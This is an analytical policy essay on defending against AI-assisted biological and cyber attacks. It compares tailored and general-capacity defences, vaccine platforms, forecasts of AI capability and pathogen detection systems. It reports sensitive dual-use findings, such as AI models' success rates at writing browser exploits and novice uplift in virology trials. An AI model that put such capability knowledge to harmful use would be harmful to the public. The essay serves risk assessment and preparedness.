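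Dugan, LaFree and Piquero (2005), in *Testing a Rational Choice Model of Airline Hijackings*, provide some support for the idea that defences stop the less determined attackers. They found that measures such as metal detectors made hijackings by people without terrorist aims less likely. Many of these hijackers wanted a ransom or a flight to Cuba. The measures had no significant effect on terrorist hijackings. However, the study divided hijackers by motive, not by skill, and its finding on terrorists is hard to reconcile with Enders and Sandler, who found that metal detectors did make terrorists hijack fewer planes.

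Clymer and colleagues reason similarly when they expect safeguards to deter novices who won't spend the time to get around them. But their example argument for an AI system's safety includes the claim that the system adds to the risk only by helping novices along one named pathway. If it could also help them along another, the risk estimate would be too low. The same applies to the invented example, where the tailored defence halves the attackers' success only because half of them can't use the second route. If AI gave those attackers the skill to use it, every attacker would succeed with probability 0.5, and the benefit of the defence would shrink back to 0.1.

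## The case for general capacity that is tailored on warning

If attackers can switch to a route that nobody has forecast, planners could wait to see which one they take and then build a tailored defence. Software companies already work this way when they write a patch after somebody reports a flaw. Supporters of this approach want governments to pay now for general capacity, such as laboratories, factories, trained staff and part-finished designs, and adapt it to the threat once it appears.

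Medicine is the main example. General capacity appeals to planners there partly because the alternative, developing a finished product for every pathogen on a list, has been very expensive.

### One product per pathogen

Critics call the older model "one bug, one drug" because each countermeasure needs its own development programme. These programmes often take years and cost billions of dollars over their lifetime, according to rebuilding.tech's *Modernizing Civilian Defenses Against Biological Threats*. Two employees of Blueprint Biosecurity wrote the paper, and their nonprofit promotes physical defences, such as air filtration, that compete for the same money. They also object to the legal limits on Project BioShield, a US fund that provides hundreds of millions of dollars a year for countermeasures. The fund can spend only on agents that the Department of Homeland Security has formally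 declared to be threats, and the department has been slow to add new ones.

The Strategic National Stockpile, the US reserve of medical supplies, reflects these priorities. From 2015 to 2021 the government committed about $4.8 billion to buying products for it. That figure excludes emergency money for COVID-19 and comes from *Public Health Preparedness* (2022), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress. Nearly $3.5 billion went on products for anthrax and smallpox. Protective equipment received about $6 million, or 0.1%, far too little to replace the respirators that officials had sent out during the 2009 influenza pandemic.

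A New York Times investigation found that one anthrax vaccine had taken up nearly half of the stockpile's annual budget over the previous decade, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *US to audit Strategic National Stockpile after New York Times investigation*. The House Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Crisis (2021) gave the same figure in a letter to the manufacturer, Emergent BioSolutions, but the letter opened an inquiry and did not report its findings. Robert Kadlec, who was then in charge of the stockpile, said he would have bought more respirators and ventilators if he could have spent less on anthrax.

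Some of the cost was due to Emergent being the only supplier. Its price rose from about $3.35 a dose in 1998 to more than $30. Each dose expires after four years, so the government had to keep buying. GAO also found that $1.7 billion of the stockpile money went on four anthrax and smallpox products that government experts had singled out, because the manufacturer might otherwise have stopped making them. The government was therefore already paying for standing capacity, but only to make those products.

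The choice of anthrax is easier to defend than the price. Letters containing anthrax killed five Americans in 2001. The subcommittee points out that anthrax last appeared in the annual US intelligence threat assessment in 2012, when the director of national intelligence judged the danger from lone actors to be low. But that judgement didn't cover states, and it came long before people worried about AI helping lone actors.

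### A smallpox vaccine used against mpox

The older model has also had a success. According to the Washington Examiner's *How badly did Biden botch monkeypox response?*, the United States invested more than $1 billion in developing the Jynneos vaccine, mainly to prepare for a smallpox attack. The vaccine also protects against mpox, a disease caused by a related virus, and US regulators licensed it for both diseases in 2019. The country therefore had a tested vaccine when mpox spread around the world in 2022.

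*Estimated Effectiveness of JYNNEOS Vaccine in Preventing Mpox* (Dalton, Diallo and colleagues, 2023) compared 309 people who had caught mpox with 608 who had not. It estimated that one dose cut the risk by 75% and two doses by 86%. The participants were volunteers who reported much of their own history, so the true figures could differ somewhat, but earlier studies gave similar results. Clinics had reported giving about 1.26 million doses by August 2023, according to the *U.S. MPV Vaccine Supply Strategy* (2023) from ASPR, the federal agency that runs the stockpile.

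Yet the stockpile was nearly empty when the outbreak began. On 18 May 2022, when doctors reported the first US case, it had 2,400 doses ready, according to GAO's *Public Health Preparedness* (2024), a later report with the same title. The country had once held some 20 million doses, according to WRAL's *U.S. Could Have Had Many More Doses of Monkeypox Vaccine This Year*, while Becker's Hospital Review puts the number that expired at about 28 million. Officials had not replaced the expired doses because they preferred to fund a longer-lasting freeze-dried version, which regulators had still not approved when mpox arrived.

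The government also owned a large amount of the vaccine in bulk, which the manufacturer stored in Denmark. Officials were slow to order it bottled, partly because vaccine loses years of shelf life once it leaves bulk storage, as a spokesperson told CNN (2022). On 9 August regulators stretched the supply by allowing a fifth of the usual dose, injected into the skin. That was 83 days after the first case, and daily cases were already around their peak.

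Denmark's experience raises a problem for plans to finish a defence after the warning. Its vaccine was already licensed and needed only bottling and delivery, so it was much closer to finished than a platform would be. The government still took most of three months to get enough of it to clinics.

### How a vaccine platform works

A platform shortens the work that comes before bottling. The best-known example uses messenger RNA (mRNA), a molecule that carries instructions for making a protein. To make an mRNA vaccine, scientists follow roughly these steps:

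1. They read the genetic sequence of the new virus.
2. They choose one of its proteins for the immune system to learn to recognise, and alter the protein if that improves the response.
3. They write the mRNA for that protein, and a factory makes it and wraps it in tiny droplets of fat.
4. They inject it into volunteers, whose cells make the protein, and check that the vaccine is safe and prevents disease.

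For the next virus, scientists can change the instructions and keep the droplets, the equipment and most of the manufacturing process. They can start work from the virus's genetic sequence, without a sample of the virus.

Moderna, an American company, developed its COVID-19 vaccine with the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). The table shows how long each stage took. The dates from the finished design to the first dose come from Gigafact, a fact-checking organisation.

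| Date | Days since sequence | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 10 January 2020 | 0 | Scientists in China publish the sequence |
| 13 January | 3 | Moderna finalises the design |
| 7 February | 28 | Moderna completes the first batch for human trials |
| 16 March | 66 | The first volunteer receives a dose |
| 29 May | 140 | A second, larger trial begins |
| 18 December | 343 | US regulators authorise emergency use |

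The design took only three days because scientists had done the hard part years earlier on the coronavirus that causes MERS, a severe respiratory disease. They had studied its spike, the protein it uses to enter cells, which changes shape during entry. NIH scientists and their collaborators found that replacing two of the spike's building blocks with another, called proline, held it in its original shape, and that the immune system then made better antibodies. According to Columbia University's *Kizzmekia Corbett* (2020), a summary of a talk by one of those scientists, they treated the MERS work as a trial of a "plug and play" approach. When the new virus's sequence appeared, they made the same two changes to its spike within a day, without first testing them in the laboratory.

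Boston magazine's *The Untold Story of Moderna’s Race for a COVID-19 Vaccine* describes how NIH and Moderna began their COVID-19 vaccine project as a dry run, to find out how quickly they could respond if a new virus threatened the world. Moderna's previous record was ten months, for a Zika vaccine.

*mRNA vaccines against viral pathogens*, a 2026 review, gives an efficacy of 94.1% for Moderna's COVID-19 vaccine in its main trial and 95% for Pfizer and BioNTech's. But coronaviruses may be unusually well suited to a vaccine platform. Scientists have known the genetic sequence of HIV since the 1980s and still have no vaccine, because the virus mutates constantly and shields the parts that antibodies would need to reach. An attacker who could choose or design a virus might look for one with the same properties.

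The timeline also shows that a platform doesn't help much with running trials or expanding production. That work filled the period after the first volunteer received a dose, which was about four-fifths of the 343 days. Even if the design had taken no time, the vaccine would have arrived only three days sooner.

Diagnostic tests may suit this approach better than vaccines, because nobody has to inject them into healthy people. Bunja (2026), in *The Shield and The Spear*, describes a US military programme that first uses broad tools to reduce the impact of an unknown agent, and then develops a test for that agent. The programme aims to go from a sample to a working test in hours instead of weeks, and to run the test on devices that medical units already have. The article comes from the agency that runs the programme and reports exercises but no measured times, so the programme may not be close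 to that goal.

### Prototype pathogens and the 100 Days Mission

The MERS work helped because MERS and COVID-19 come from related viruses. The US National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases (NIAID) wants to create that kind of advantage deliberately. *Trimming tiers*, a 2025 paper on dangerous pathogens, describes NIAID's proposal to choose one or more prototype pathogens from each virus family that infects people and might cause a pandemic. Researchers would study the prototypes closely, fill gaps in knowledge about their families, and apply the results to any relative that appears later.

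Nipah virus, which causes repeated outbreaks with some spread between people, is one of NIAID's prototypes. A method that stabilises a Nipah protein might work for other viruses in the same family, according to *Promoting versatile vaccine development for emerging pandemics* (2021). Companies have little reason to do this research if they can only profit by selling a Nipah vaccine, since few people would buy one. The research is mainly valuable as preparation for a virus that doesn't exist yet, so governments and charities would probably have to pay for it.

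A prototype programme still depends on a forecast, though a less exact one than a finished vaccine needs. Planners have to decide that coronaviruses are worth studying, but they don't have to predict SARS-CoV-2 itself. This seems reasonable for natural outbreaks, because most new human viruses have known relatives. The approach is less reliable against engineered threats, and it offers nothing against mirror bacteria, which have no relatives.

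In 2021, the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), an international organisation that funds vaccine development, proposed a target for this kind of work, and the G7 countries endorsed it. The target, called the 100 Days Mission, is to have a vaccine ready for its first authorisation and for large-scale manufacture within 100 days of recognising a new pandemic threat, which is less than a third of the time Moderna took.

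The 100-Day Mission relies on a "vaccine library", a collection of prototype vaccines that scientists can adapt quickly. The priorities listed in *100-Day Mission for Future Pandemic Vaccines*, a 2025 paper, include the families of the Ebola, Zika, Nipah and polio viruses. The main obstacles it identifies are the lack of a quick route through regulation and the difficulty of expanding production fast enough.

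The 100-day target would be hard to meet. In 2020, Moderna's first volunteer received a dose on day 66, and the trials took 277 days. If the first dose again came on day 66, researchers would have 34 days for trials. Prototype vaccines could let researchers do some of this work before the warning. If people have already received a vaccine against a closely related virus, made in the same way, researchers will know a good deal about the new vaccine's safety and the right dose. They can't show in advance that it prevents the new disease, so regulators would have to authorise it from early results or accept a strong immune response as a substitute for proof of protection.

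AI might shorten some of these stages. The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) recommends using AI to design countermeasures and having the data, test facilities and experts in place before a crisis. Faster design would save very little time for another coronavirus, but it could save much more for a virus family with no prototype, because scientists would first have to work out which protein to target.

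The 2026 Bundibugyo outbreak was a fairly favourable test of the idea, and the result was poor. Scientists had a successful vaccine to copy, Ervebo, and the virus family was already a priority for the library. Experts still expected the faster of the two retargeted vaccines to need months of work before an efficacy trial could begin.

### Thirty-three doublings

A vaccine in 100 days would be a great achievement, but it could still come too late. If $N_0$ people have the disease when the warning comes, and the number of infections doubles every $d$ days, then after $T$ days the total is

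$$N(T)=N_0\times 2^{T/d}.$$

*The Four Pillars* assumes that infections double every three days. At that rate, a single case would double 33 times in 100 days and become $2^{33}$, or about 8.6 billion, which is more than the world's population.

No real epidemic would get that far, because growth slows as the virus runs out of people to infect and as frightened people stay at home. But by the time the virus is running out of people to infect, most people have already caught the disease. Staying at home does slow the spread, but it is very disruptive if nobody has prepared for it. So a platform can't be the whole plan against a fast pandemic. The plan also needs barriers, such as respirators, to give the platform time to work.

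The same formula gives a rough idea of how much the spread has to slow. Suppose planners want to keep total infections below one million until the vaccine is ready. The table shows the shortest doubling time that would achieve this, for a vaccine that takes 100 days and for one that takes as long as Moderna's.

| Infections at the warning | Doubling time needed, 100-day vaccine | Doubling time needed, 343-day vaccine |
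|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 days | 17 days |
| 1,000 | 10 days | 34 days |
| 100,000 | 30 days | 103 days |

If there are 1,000 infections at the time of the warning and a vaccine takes 100 days, other defences would have to lengthen the doubling time from three days to ten. That would be hard but seems possible for a society that already has the equipment. If the vaccine takes 343 days, those defences would have to lengthen the doubling time to 34 days, which means keeping the epidemic nearly stopped for most of a year.

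A faster platform and barriers therefore make each other more useful. Earlier detection helps both, since an outbreak that doubles every three days takes about 30 days to grow from one infection to 1,000. An attacker can eliminate those 30 days by infecting 1,000 people at the start, and even perfect detection would not recover them.

These figures are somewhat optimistic about vaccines. The 100 days end when the vaccine is ready for authorisation. Clinics then have to give it to people, whose immunity takes weeks to develop. The two doses of Jynneos, for example, are four weeks apart.

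### Keeping the capacity ready

General capacity has to work at short notice after years without use, and planners can easily pay for capacity that turns out not to exist. In 2012 the US government gave the anthrax vaccine maker Emergent a $163 million contract to expand a Baltimore factory for use in a pandemic. The company had to show that it could make 50 million doses of influenza vaccine within four months. A 2019 government review found that Emergent's ability to deliver in a pandemic was still largely unproven, and the company missed the contract's final deadline in June 2020, according to the House Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Crisis.

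That same month the government gave Emergent another $628 million to make COVID-19 vaccines. Inspectors found poorly trained staff and quality-control problems at the factory. Workers there later contaminated a batch of Johnson & Johnson's vaccine with ingredients from AstraZeneca's, and Emergent had to destroy up to 15 million doses. None of the contaminated vaccine reached the public, but the government had spent eight years and a lot of money on a reserve that failed when it was needed.

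The comparison with Moderna suggests that capacity is more dependable if people use it regularly. Moderna's staff had recently made a Zika vaccine and were about to practise on a new virus, while Emergent never completed the demonstration in its contract. Planners can't test general capacity as simply as NIOSH tests a filter, but they could hold regular drills in which a team has to produce a vaccine batch from an unfamiliar genetic sequence by a deadline. If the team failed, planners would find out before an epidemic.

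Capacity also depends on governments continuing to pay for it. On 5 August 2025 the US Department of Health and Human Services announced it would wind down 22 mRNA vaccine projects worth nearly $500 million. Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary, said mRNA vaccines do not protect effectively against upper respiratory infections such as COVID-19 and flu. He wanted to move the money to broader vaccine platforms that would keep working as viruses mutate.

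His complaint had some basis, because the COVID-19 vaccines became much less effective at preventing infection as new variants spread, though they still protected people well against severe illness. But for a planner who intends to tailor a vaccine on warning, mRNA's main attraction is how soon the first doses arrive, and a vaccine that needs updating later is far better than none. Critics, including the epidemiologist Michael Osterholm, warned that the decision would leave the country less able to respond to a new pandemic. They seem right, at least until another platform can match mRNA's speed.

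In May 2025 the department had already cancelled a contract with Moderna for a pandemic influenza vaccine. In December CEPI agreed to help pay for the vaccine's final-stage trial, so the work could continue without the US government. Funding from several countries would make platforms less vulnerable to a change of policy in any one of them. It would not fully protect a country that had let its own factories close, because in a pandemic the countries with factories would probably vaccinate their own people first.

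## How well AI threats can be forecast

Planners who tailor their defences first need to know well ahead which attack to build against, and even those who keep general capacity in reserve need a warning before they can use it. A forecast helps them only if it leaves enough time. If the lead time is $L$ months, and the defence takes $B$ months to build and deploy, then the defence is ready in time only if

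$$L > B.$$

Deployment is easy to leave out of $B$. A finished vaccine can take months to reach clinics, as happened in the mpox outbreak, and a software patch does nothing until people install it.

A late defence can still help. A vaccine that arrives in the middle of an epidemic protects people who haven't yet caught the disease. But a defence against a single attack that does all its damage at once is useless unless it is ready before the attack.

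### How forecast error uses up lead time

Suppose an attack becomes possible once AI reaches some level of capability $C^*$. The best systems are now at $C_0$, and their capability doubles every $d$ months. The threat then arrives after

$$L = d\,\log_2\frac{C^*}{C_0}$$

months. If planners have underestimated today's capability by a factor of $k$, the true level is $kC_0$, and the true lead time is

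$$d\,\log_2\frac{C^*}{kC_0} = L - d\,\log_2 k.$$

If planners underestimate today's AI capability by a factor of $k$, and capability doubles every $d$ months, the threat arrives $d\log_2 k$ months earlier than they expect. An underestimate by a factor of four is two doublings, so the threat arrives 8 months early if capability doubles every 4 months and 16 months early if it doubles every 8. Planners lose more time when progress is slower because they expected two more doublings before the threat arrived, and slow doublings take longer. They lose the same amount of time if they are right about today's AI but the attack needs only a quarter of the capability they assumed.

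For example, suppose planners expect a threat in 18 months and need 12 months to build the defence, about as long as Moderna's COVID-19 vaccine took. If they are wrong by a factor of four and capability doubles every 4 months, the threat arrives in month 10, two months before the defence. If it doubles every 8 months, the threat arrives in month 2.

Planners can also get the doubling time wrong. If the threat is $n$ doublings away and they expect each to take $d_f$ months but it takes $d$, the threat arrives $n(d_f-d)$ months earlier than forecast. This error grows with $n$, so it does the most harm to defences that take years to build.

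Errors in the other direction are less dangerous but still cost money, as with the Jynneos doses that expired before the mpox outbreak.

### Hacking ability grew faster than the trend

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, has already had to revise its estimate of how fast their hacking ability is growing. It gives models self-contained hacking tasks and records how long each would take a human expert, based partly on timed attempts and partly on experts' estimates. It then works out the length of task that a model completes 80% of the time. In November 2025 AISI estimated that this length doubled every 8 months, but by February 2026 it had shortened the estimate to 4.7 months, according to its *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. Two new models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, then did much better than either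 trend implied.

AISI estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5, an earlier Anthropic model, could reliably complete tasks that take an expert 16 minutes. An eight-hour task is 30 times as long, or about 4.9 doublings away. By a rough calculation, models would reach that length in 39 months on the November estimate and 23 months on the February estimate. But Mythos Preview completed all six of AISI's tasks of eight hours or more, on every attempt, within about eight months of Sonnet 4.5's release. A planner who relied on the November estimate would have expected this capability more than two and a half years too late.

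Six tasks are too few to measure how far the newest models have got, and AISI doesn't know whether these models' results mark a faster trend or a one-off jump. AISI also limits how much text a model can process on each task, which makes the models look weaker than they are. But in its tests on simulated company networks, nobody defended the networks and the models started with access to them, so the results are weak evidence of how models would perform in attacks on a well-defended company.

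A later version of Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the harder of AISI's two network attacks. Planners who wait for a warning could miss a jump in capability like this if they only pay attention when a company launches a new model.

Anthropic's own test on the Firefox browser showed an even sharper change. Its model Claude Opus 4.6 had found flaws in Firefox, and the company tested whether the model could turn them into exploits, or working attacks. To succeed, the model had to read and write a file on the target computer, as an attacker would. It succeeded twice in several hundred attempts, which cost about $4,000 in total.

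*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic repeated the experiment with the newer model. Mythos Preview started from 50 types of crash that Opus 4.6 had discovered, and tried five times to exploit each one. It produced a working exploit in 181 attempts and partly succeeded in another 29, by taking control of the processor's registers. Its rate of working exploits was 72%, compared with 1% or less for Opus 4.6.

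These numbers have three limitations. Anthropic ran both tests on its own models. The test environment lacked the browser's sandbox, which is meant to contain a successful attack, so most of these exploits would not have worked on an ordinary user's computer. Almost every successful run identified the same two flaws as the most promising, so Mythos Preview had not learned to exploit 181 different flaws.

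But there is some outside evidence of a large jump. Mozilla fixed 271 security flaws in Firefox after scanning its code with an early version of Mythos Preview, compared with 22 after using Opus 4.6, according to Expert Insights' *Claude Mythos Finds 271 New Firefox Vulnerabilities* (2026). This evidence is about finding flaws, though, which Opus 4.6 was already fairly good at.

A month before it announced Mythos Preview, Anthropic wrote that Opus 4.6 was far better at finding and fixing flaws than at exploiting them. That statement described only Opus 4.6, and a planner who treated it as a forecast would have had little time to reconsider. Carlini and colleagues say that Anthropic didn't explicitly train Mythos Preview to write exploits, and that the ability came from general improvements in coding, reasoning and working without supervision. If that is right, outsiders can't predict such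 a jump just by asking which dangerous skills a developer is working on.

### What experts expected

Experts have also tended to underestimate how well AI would do on tests. The Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biosecurity and biology when AI would match a top team of virologists at troubleshooting laboratory experiments. Most expected this after 2030. OpenAI's o3 model had done it by April 2025, within months of the survey, according to the institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*.

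The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports a similar error in programming. In late 2025 the survey's median expert predicted that the best AI would solve 14% of the problems on a hard coding test in 2026, and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. The jump was only a few problems, however. A reader pointed out in a comment on the post that the test had only 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 solved five, and that earlier models had solved three between them.

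Forecasters don't always underestimate AI progress. In December 2024, a writer at the AI blog Planned Obsolescence made predictions for the end of 2025 that were somewhat too high for AI test scores and much too low for AI companies' revenue. So planners can't correct for underestimates simply by assuming that every forecast is too slow.

### A trial with novices

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether AI helps beginners do the kind of work needed to make a virus from its genetic sequence. They recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with at most two weeks' experience of the relevant laboratory methods. They randomly assigned 76 to use the internet without AI, while the other 77 could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, including o3, without the usual safety filters.

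The participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks to complete a series of tasks, working alone and without instructions. The three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a type of virus that researchers commonly use to carry genes into cells. Staff who didn't know which group a sample came from judged the results.

| Result | With AI | Internet only |
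|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) |
| Completed the cell-growing task | 68.8% | 55.3% |

Neither difference was statistically significant. The same model that had matched top virologists on a written test did not visibly help beginners finish the work. Participants in both groups rated YouTube more useful than any single AI model, and those with AI came to think less of its help over the weeks.

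Experts overestimated this result, whereas they had underestimated the test scores. FRI asked 77 people to predict the outcome. The median forecast was 27% success with AI and 12% without, according to Parry, Williams and colleagues in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. Virologists, who knew most about the work, were furthest off, with forecasts of 40% and 30%. Superforecasters came closest, at 16% and 8%, but they still expected AI to double the success rate.

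The trial could easily have missed a real benefit from AI, because so few people in either group finished the core tasks. Hong and colleagues calculate that if AI had doubled the odds of finishing, they would have had only a 36% chance of detecting it. When they pooled the results from all the tasks, their best estimate was that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. People with AI also got further through almost every stage of the work.

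The trial also differed from a real attack. The researchers supplied a fully equipped laboratory and simplified some of the tasks, which made the work easier than it would be for an attacker. But an attacker could spend longer than eight weeks, practise more with AI, or already have some training. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as an estimate of the worst case.

### Newer models

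Nobody seems to have published a repeat of this trial with 2026 models. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) examined the participants' conversations with the models and found that the models often gave wrong advice, such as recommending the wrong pieces of DNA. This may partly explain why the AI failed to help. Models from 2026 gave more accurate advice. Many people had attributed the result to a lack of tacit knowledge, the practical skill that comes from doing laboratory work and is hard to put into words. But if bad advice was a large part of the problem, better models could remove that obstacle quite quickly.

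Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, go further and argue that the simplest route to misusing biology needs only basic laboratory skills. If so, planners have set $C^*$ too high in the formula above and have less lead time than they think, even if they have measured AI capabilities perfectly.

AI has helped beginners much more with planning than with practical work. AISI found that non-experts were almost five times as likely to write a workable plan for recreating a virus with AI as with the internet alone, according to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds*. A review, *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), cites another study in which beginners with AI were 4.16 times as accurate on a range of computer-based biology tasks. An attacker with a good plan would still have to make the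 virus, but could concentrate on that practical work.

The forecasters in FRI's survey expect little change. After learning the result, they predicted that 7% of people with AI would finish the core tasks if somebody repeated the trial in 2026, and 11% in 2030. These forecasts may be too low, given how badly experts have underestimated AI on written tests. Only another trial can show whether they are. This one took eight weeks in the laboratory and about six more months to publish, so the results of such trials will probably always be about models that are already out of date.

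### Capability, use and form

All this evidence concerns what AI can do, or what it helps people do in a test. Planners who want a tailored defence also have to forecast whether attackers will use the capability and what form the attack will take.

Forecasts of how people will use AI are far less certain than forecasts of its test scores. Parry and colleagues asked forecasters for the probability that people would cause a very large disease outbreak in 2028, by accident or on purpose. The median answer was 0.3%, but a quarter of forecasters said 0.005% or less and another quarter said 1% or more, which is at least 200 times as high. The trial lowered the median only to 0.2%.

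Experts' views about how AI capability affects use also seem unstable. In FRI's earlier survey, the median expert thought that the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic would rise from 0.3% to 1.5% if AI matched the top virologists. AI did match them, yet the later panel still gave a baseline risk of 0.3%. The panels had different members and answered slightly different questions, so the estimates don't quite contradict each other, but a planner could hardly base a budget on either one.

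There is even less evidence on whether the form of an AI threat can be forecast. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* found that experts and superforecasters think a major AI-driven disaster is more likely than not by 2050, which does not help a planner decide what to build. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will an AI-enabled cyber-attack, attributed to a state actor, cause significant disruption* (2025) was more specific, with 67 people forecasting the chance of an attack on the critical infrastructure of a G20 country before July 2026. Even with a perfect forecast, a power company would not have known which of its systems to protect. Sella Nevo, who directs RAND's centre on AI and security, says in Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* that nobody knows exactly how fast AI will advance in biology or who will try to exploit it first. Some forecasts of form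 may be secret, since publishing a list of the most promising attacks would help attackers.

The form of a threat is easier to predict if planners don't ask for too much detail. Carlini and colleagues think that cyberattacks have kept the same basic form since 2006, and that even Mythos Preview relied on well-understood techniques. Mythos Preview also found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Nobody could have planned for an attack on that particular flaw, because anyone who knew about it would have fixed it. But planners could have predicted that attackers would exploit mistakes in how programs handle memory, which is enough detail for some defences.

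When planners know what form a threat will take, they can allow for long lead times by starting early. In 2016 the US standards agency NIST began work on encryption that could withstand quantum computers, although it knew that such computers were probably more than a decade away. It could start then because researchers already understood which kinds of encryption a quantum computer would break. Only the date was uncertain, and an error of a year or two matters much less when there is a decade to prepare. Nobody has comparable knowledge of which pathogen an AI-assisted attacker would choose.

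These three forecasts affect the budget differently. If nobody attacks, broad and tailored defences are both wasted, so the forecast of use mainly affects how much to spend in total. Form and timing affect how to divide it. Take again the broad defence that cuts the damage from any attack by 40% and the equally priced tailored one that cuts it by 90% if the forecast is right. Let $p$ be the probability that an attack takes the forecast form, and $q$ the probability that the tailored defence is ready before it. If the broad defence is already in place, and a late defence is useless, the tailored one is the better buy only if

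$$0.9\,p\,q > 0.4.$$

A planner who is 60% confident about the threat's form would therefore need to be at least 74% confident that the defence will be ready in time. That confidence may be reasonable for a software patch, but for a defence that takes a year or more to build, it would require much better forecasts of AI progress than AISI or FRI's experts have made so far.

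## Detecting pathogens that nobody has listed

Forecasters can't predict which pathogen an attacker would choose, so a detector designed for only certain pathogens may miss it. In 2003 the United States began testing the air in its cities for a short list of biological weapons. Researchers are now trying to detect pathogens without such a list by sequencing all the genetic material in sewage.

### BioWatch

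By 2015 the air-testing system, BioWatch, had about 600 collectors in more than 30 cities, most of them outdoors. GAO's *DHS Should Not Pursue BioWatch Upgrades or Enhancements* (2015) describes how it worked. Each collector drew air through a filter, which technicians took to a public health laboratory. The laboratory tested the filter for five agents using the polymerase chain reaction (PCR), which copies chosen stretches of DNA until there is enough to detect. If a test was positive, the laboratory looked for other stretches of the same agent's DNA and declared an alarm only if it found those too. The alarm came 12 to 36 hours after the agent reached the collector.

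PCR copies only stretches of DNA chosen in advance, so BioWatch could not detect an agent that wasn't on its list. The list also changed with official assessments of threat. In 2008 the programme stopped testing for the bacterium *Brucella* because the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had moved it to a lower threat category.

BioWatch had cost about $1 billion by 2012, according to the Los Angeles Times (2012), and its budget for 2015 was nearly $87 million. From 2003 through 2014 it raised 149 alarms, and GAO reports that none came from an attack or a threat to public health. Most came from harmless, naturally occurring relatives of the bacterium that causes tularemia, a serious infection. Before BioWatch, nobody had a reason to find out how common these relatives were.

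Officials at the Department of Homeland Security, which runs the system, argued that because it had detected something real, these were not false positives, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. system to detect bioterrorism can't be counted on, government watchdog finds* (2015). It had detected something real, but that wouldn't help a health official deciding whether to give a whole city antibiotics.

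The tests were very accurate. If 600 collectors each produce one sample a day, 149 alarms in 12 years is roughly one for every 18,000 samples. But with so many samples, even this error rate produced about one false alarm a month, and attacks are so rare that there were no true ones. The department changed its tests in 2011 and 2012, and had no more alarms between the last change and the end of 2014. However, a stricter test is usually more likely to miss an agent that is there, and new harmless relatives of these agents keep evolving.

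Nobody knows whether BioWatch would have detected an attack. Officials said it could detect one large enough to cause 10,000 casualties, but GAO found that they had never set the performance requirements needed to support this claim. They also couldn't test the system directly, because that would have meant releasing a real biological weapon in a city.

### Reading everything in the sample

Metagenomic sequencing replaces BioWatch's five tests with a reading of whatever DNA or RNA is in the sample. Much of the American work comes from the Nucleic Acid Observatory, a project of the nonprofit SecureBio that now calls itself SecureBio Detection. Jeff Kaufman, who co-leads it, explained the process in a talk at a defence conference. It goes roughly like this:

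1. Staff collect sewage, or swab the noses of people in busy public places and pool the swabs.
2. A laboratory extracts the DNA and RNA and concentrates the part that comes from viruses.
3. A sequencing machine reads the fragments. A typical sewage sample gets one to two billion reads.
4. Software compares the reads with known genomes and sets aside the ordinary background, such as gut bacteria and plant viruses from food.
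5. Software flags any remaining reads that look dangerous, and an analyst checks them.

The range of pathogens the system can detect depends on how it flags sequences. Matching reads to known human viruses covers far more than five agents, but it won't find a new virus, and Kaufman doesn't count it as pathogen-agnostic. His group's main method looks for signs of genetic engineering, where a known virus's sequence joins one that doesn't belong there. When the group added engineered viral particles to real sewage, this method achieved 79–89% of the best possible performance. It still has to recognise the original virus, as does another method that flags known sequences that are becoming more common.

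Two further methods would need no list. One looks for any fragment that is growing exponentially, and the other flags anything unexpected in the sample. The first needs more data than the group had at the time of the talk, and Kaufman calls the second a major research problem. *Comparing sampling strategies for early detection* explains that ordinary changes in who uses a sewer and which microbes live in it also interfere more with methods that rely on growth. The parts that work now therefore depend on a list, though it is very long and includes altered versions of its entries.

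### How many reads it takes

A sequencing machine reads fragments more or less at random, so the number of reads from a pathogen depends on how much of the sample it makes up:

$$\text{expected pathogen reads}=\text{total reads}\times\text{pathogen's share of the genetic material}.$$

The share rises with the number of people infected. If a fraction $i$ of the population catches the virus in a given week, its share is about $b\,i$, where $b$ depends on the virus, the sewer and the laboratory. Suppose the laboratory sequences $n$ reads every week. Adding up the weeks since the outbreak began gives

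$$K = n\,b\,c,$$

where $K$ is the expected number of pathogen reads so far and $c$ is the fraction of people who have ever caught the virus. The system raises an alarm when $K$ reaches some threshold.

Grimm, Kaufman and colleagues, in *Inferring the sensitivity of wastewater metagenomic sequencing for early detection of viruses*, estimated $b$ by comparing old sewage data with the number of people known to have been ill at the time. In the most favourable of three American datasets, a week in which 1% of people caught SARS-CoV-2 would give the virus a share of $2.4\times10^{-7}$, or about one read in four million. If the alarm needs 100 reads, the laboratory must sequence

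$$n=\frac{100}{2.4\times10^{-7}}\approx 420\text{ million}$$

reads a week to detect the virus by the time 1% of people have caught it. (The study's own figure is 430 million, because it rounded later.) This would cost about $144,000 a year for one site, or $2,800 a week.

The laboratory needs a hundred times as many reads to detect the virus when only 0.01% of people have caught it. The cost rises only about fourteenfold, to $38,000 a week, because large sequencing runs are cheaper per read. The other two datasets give much higher figures.

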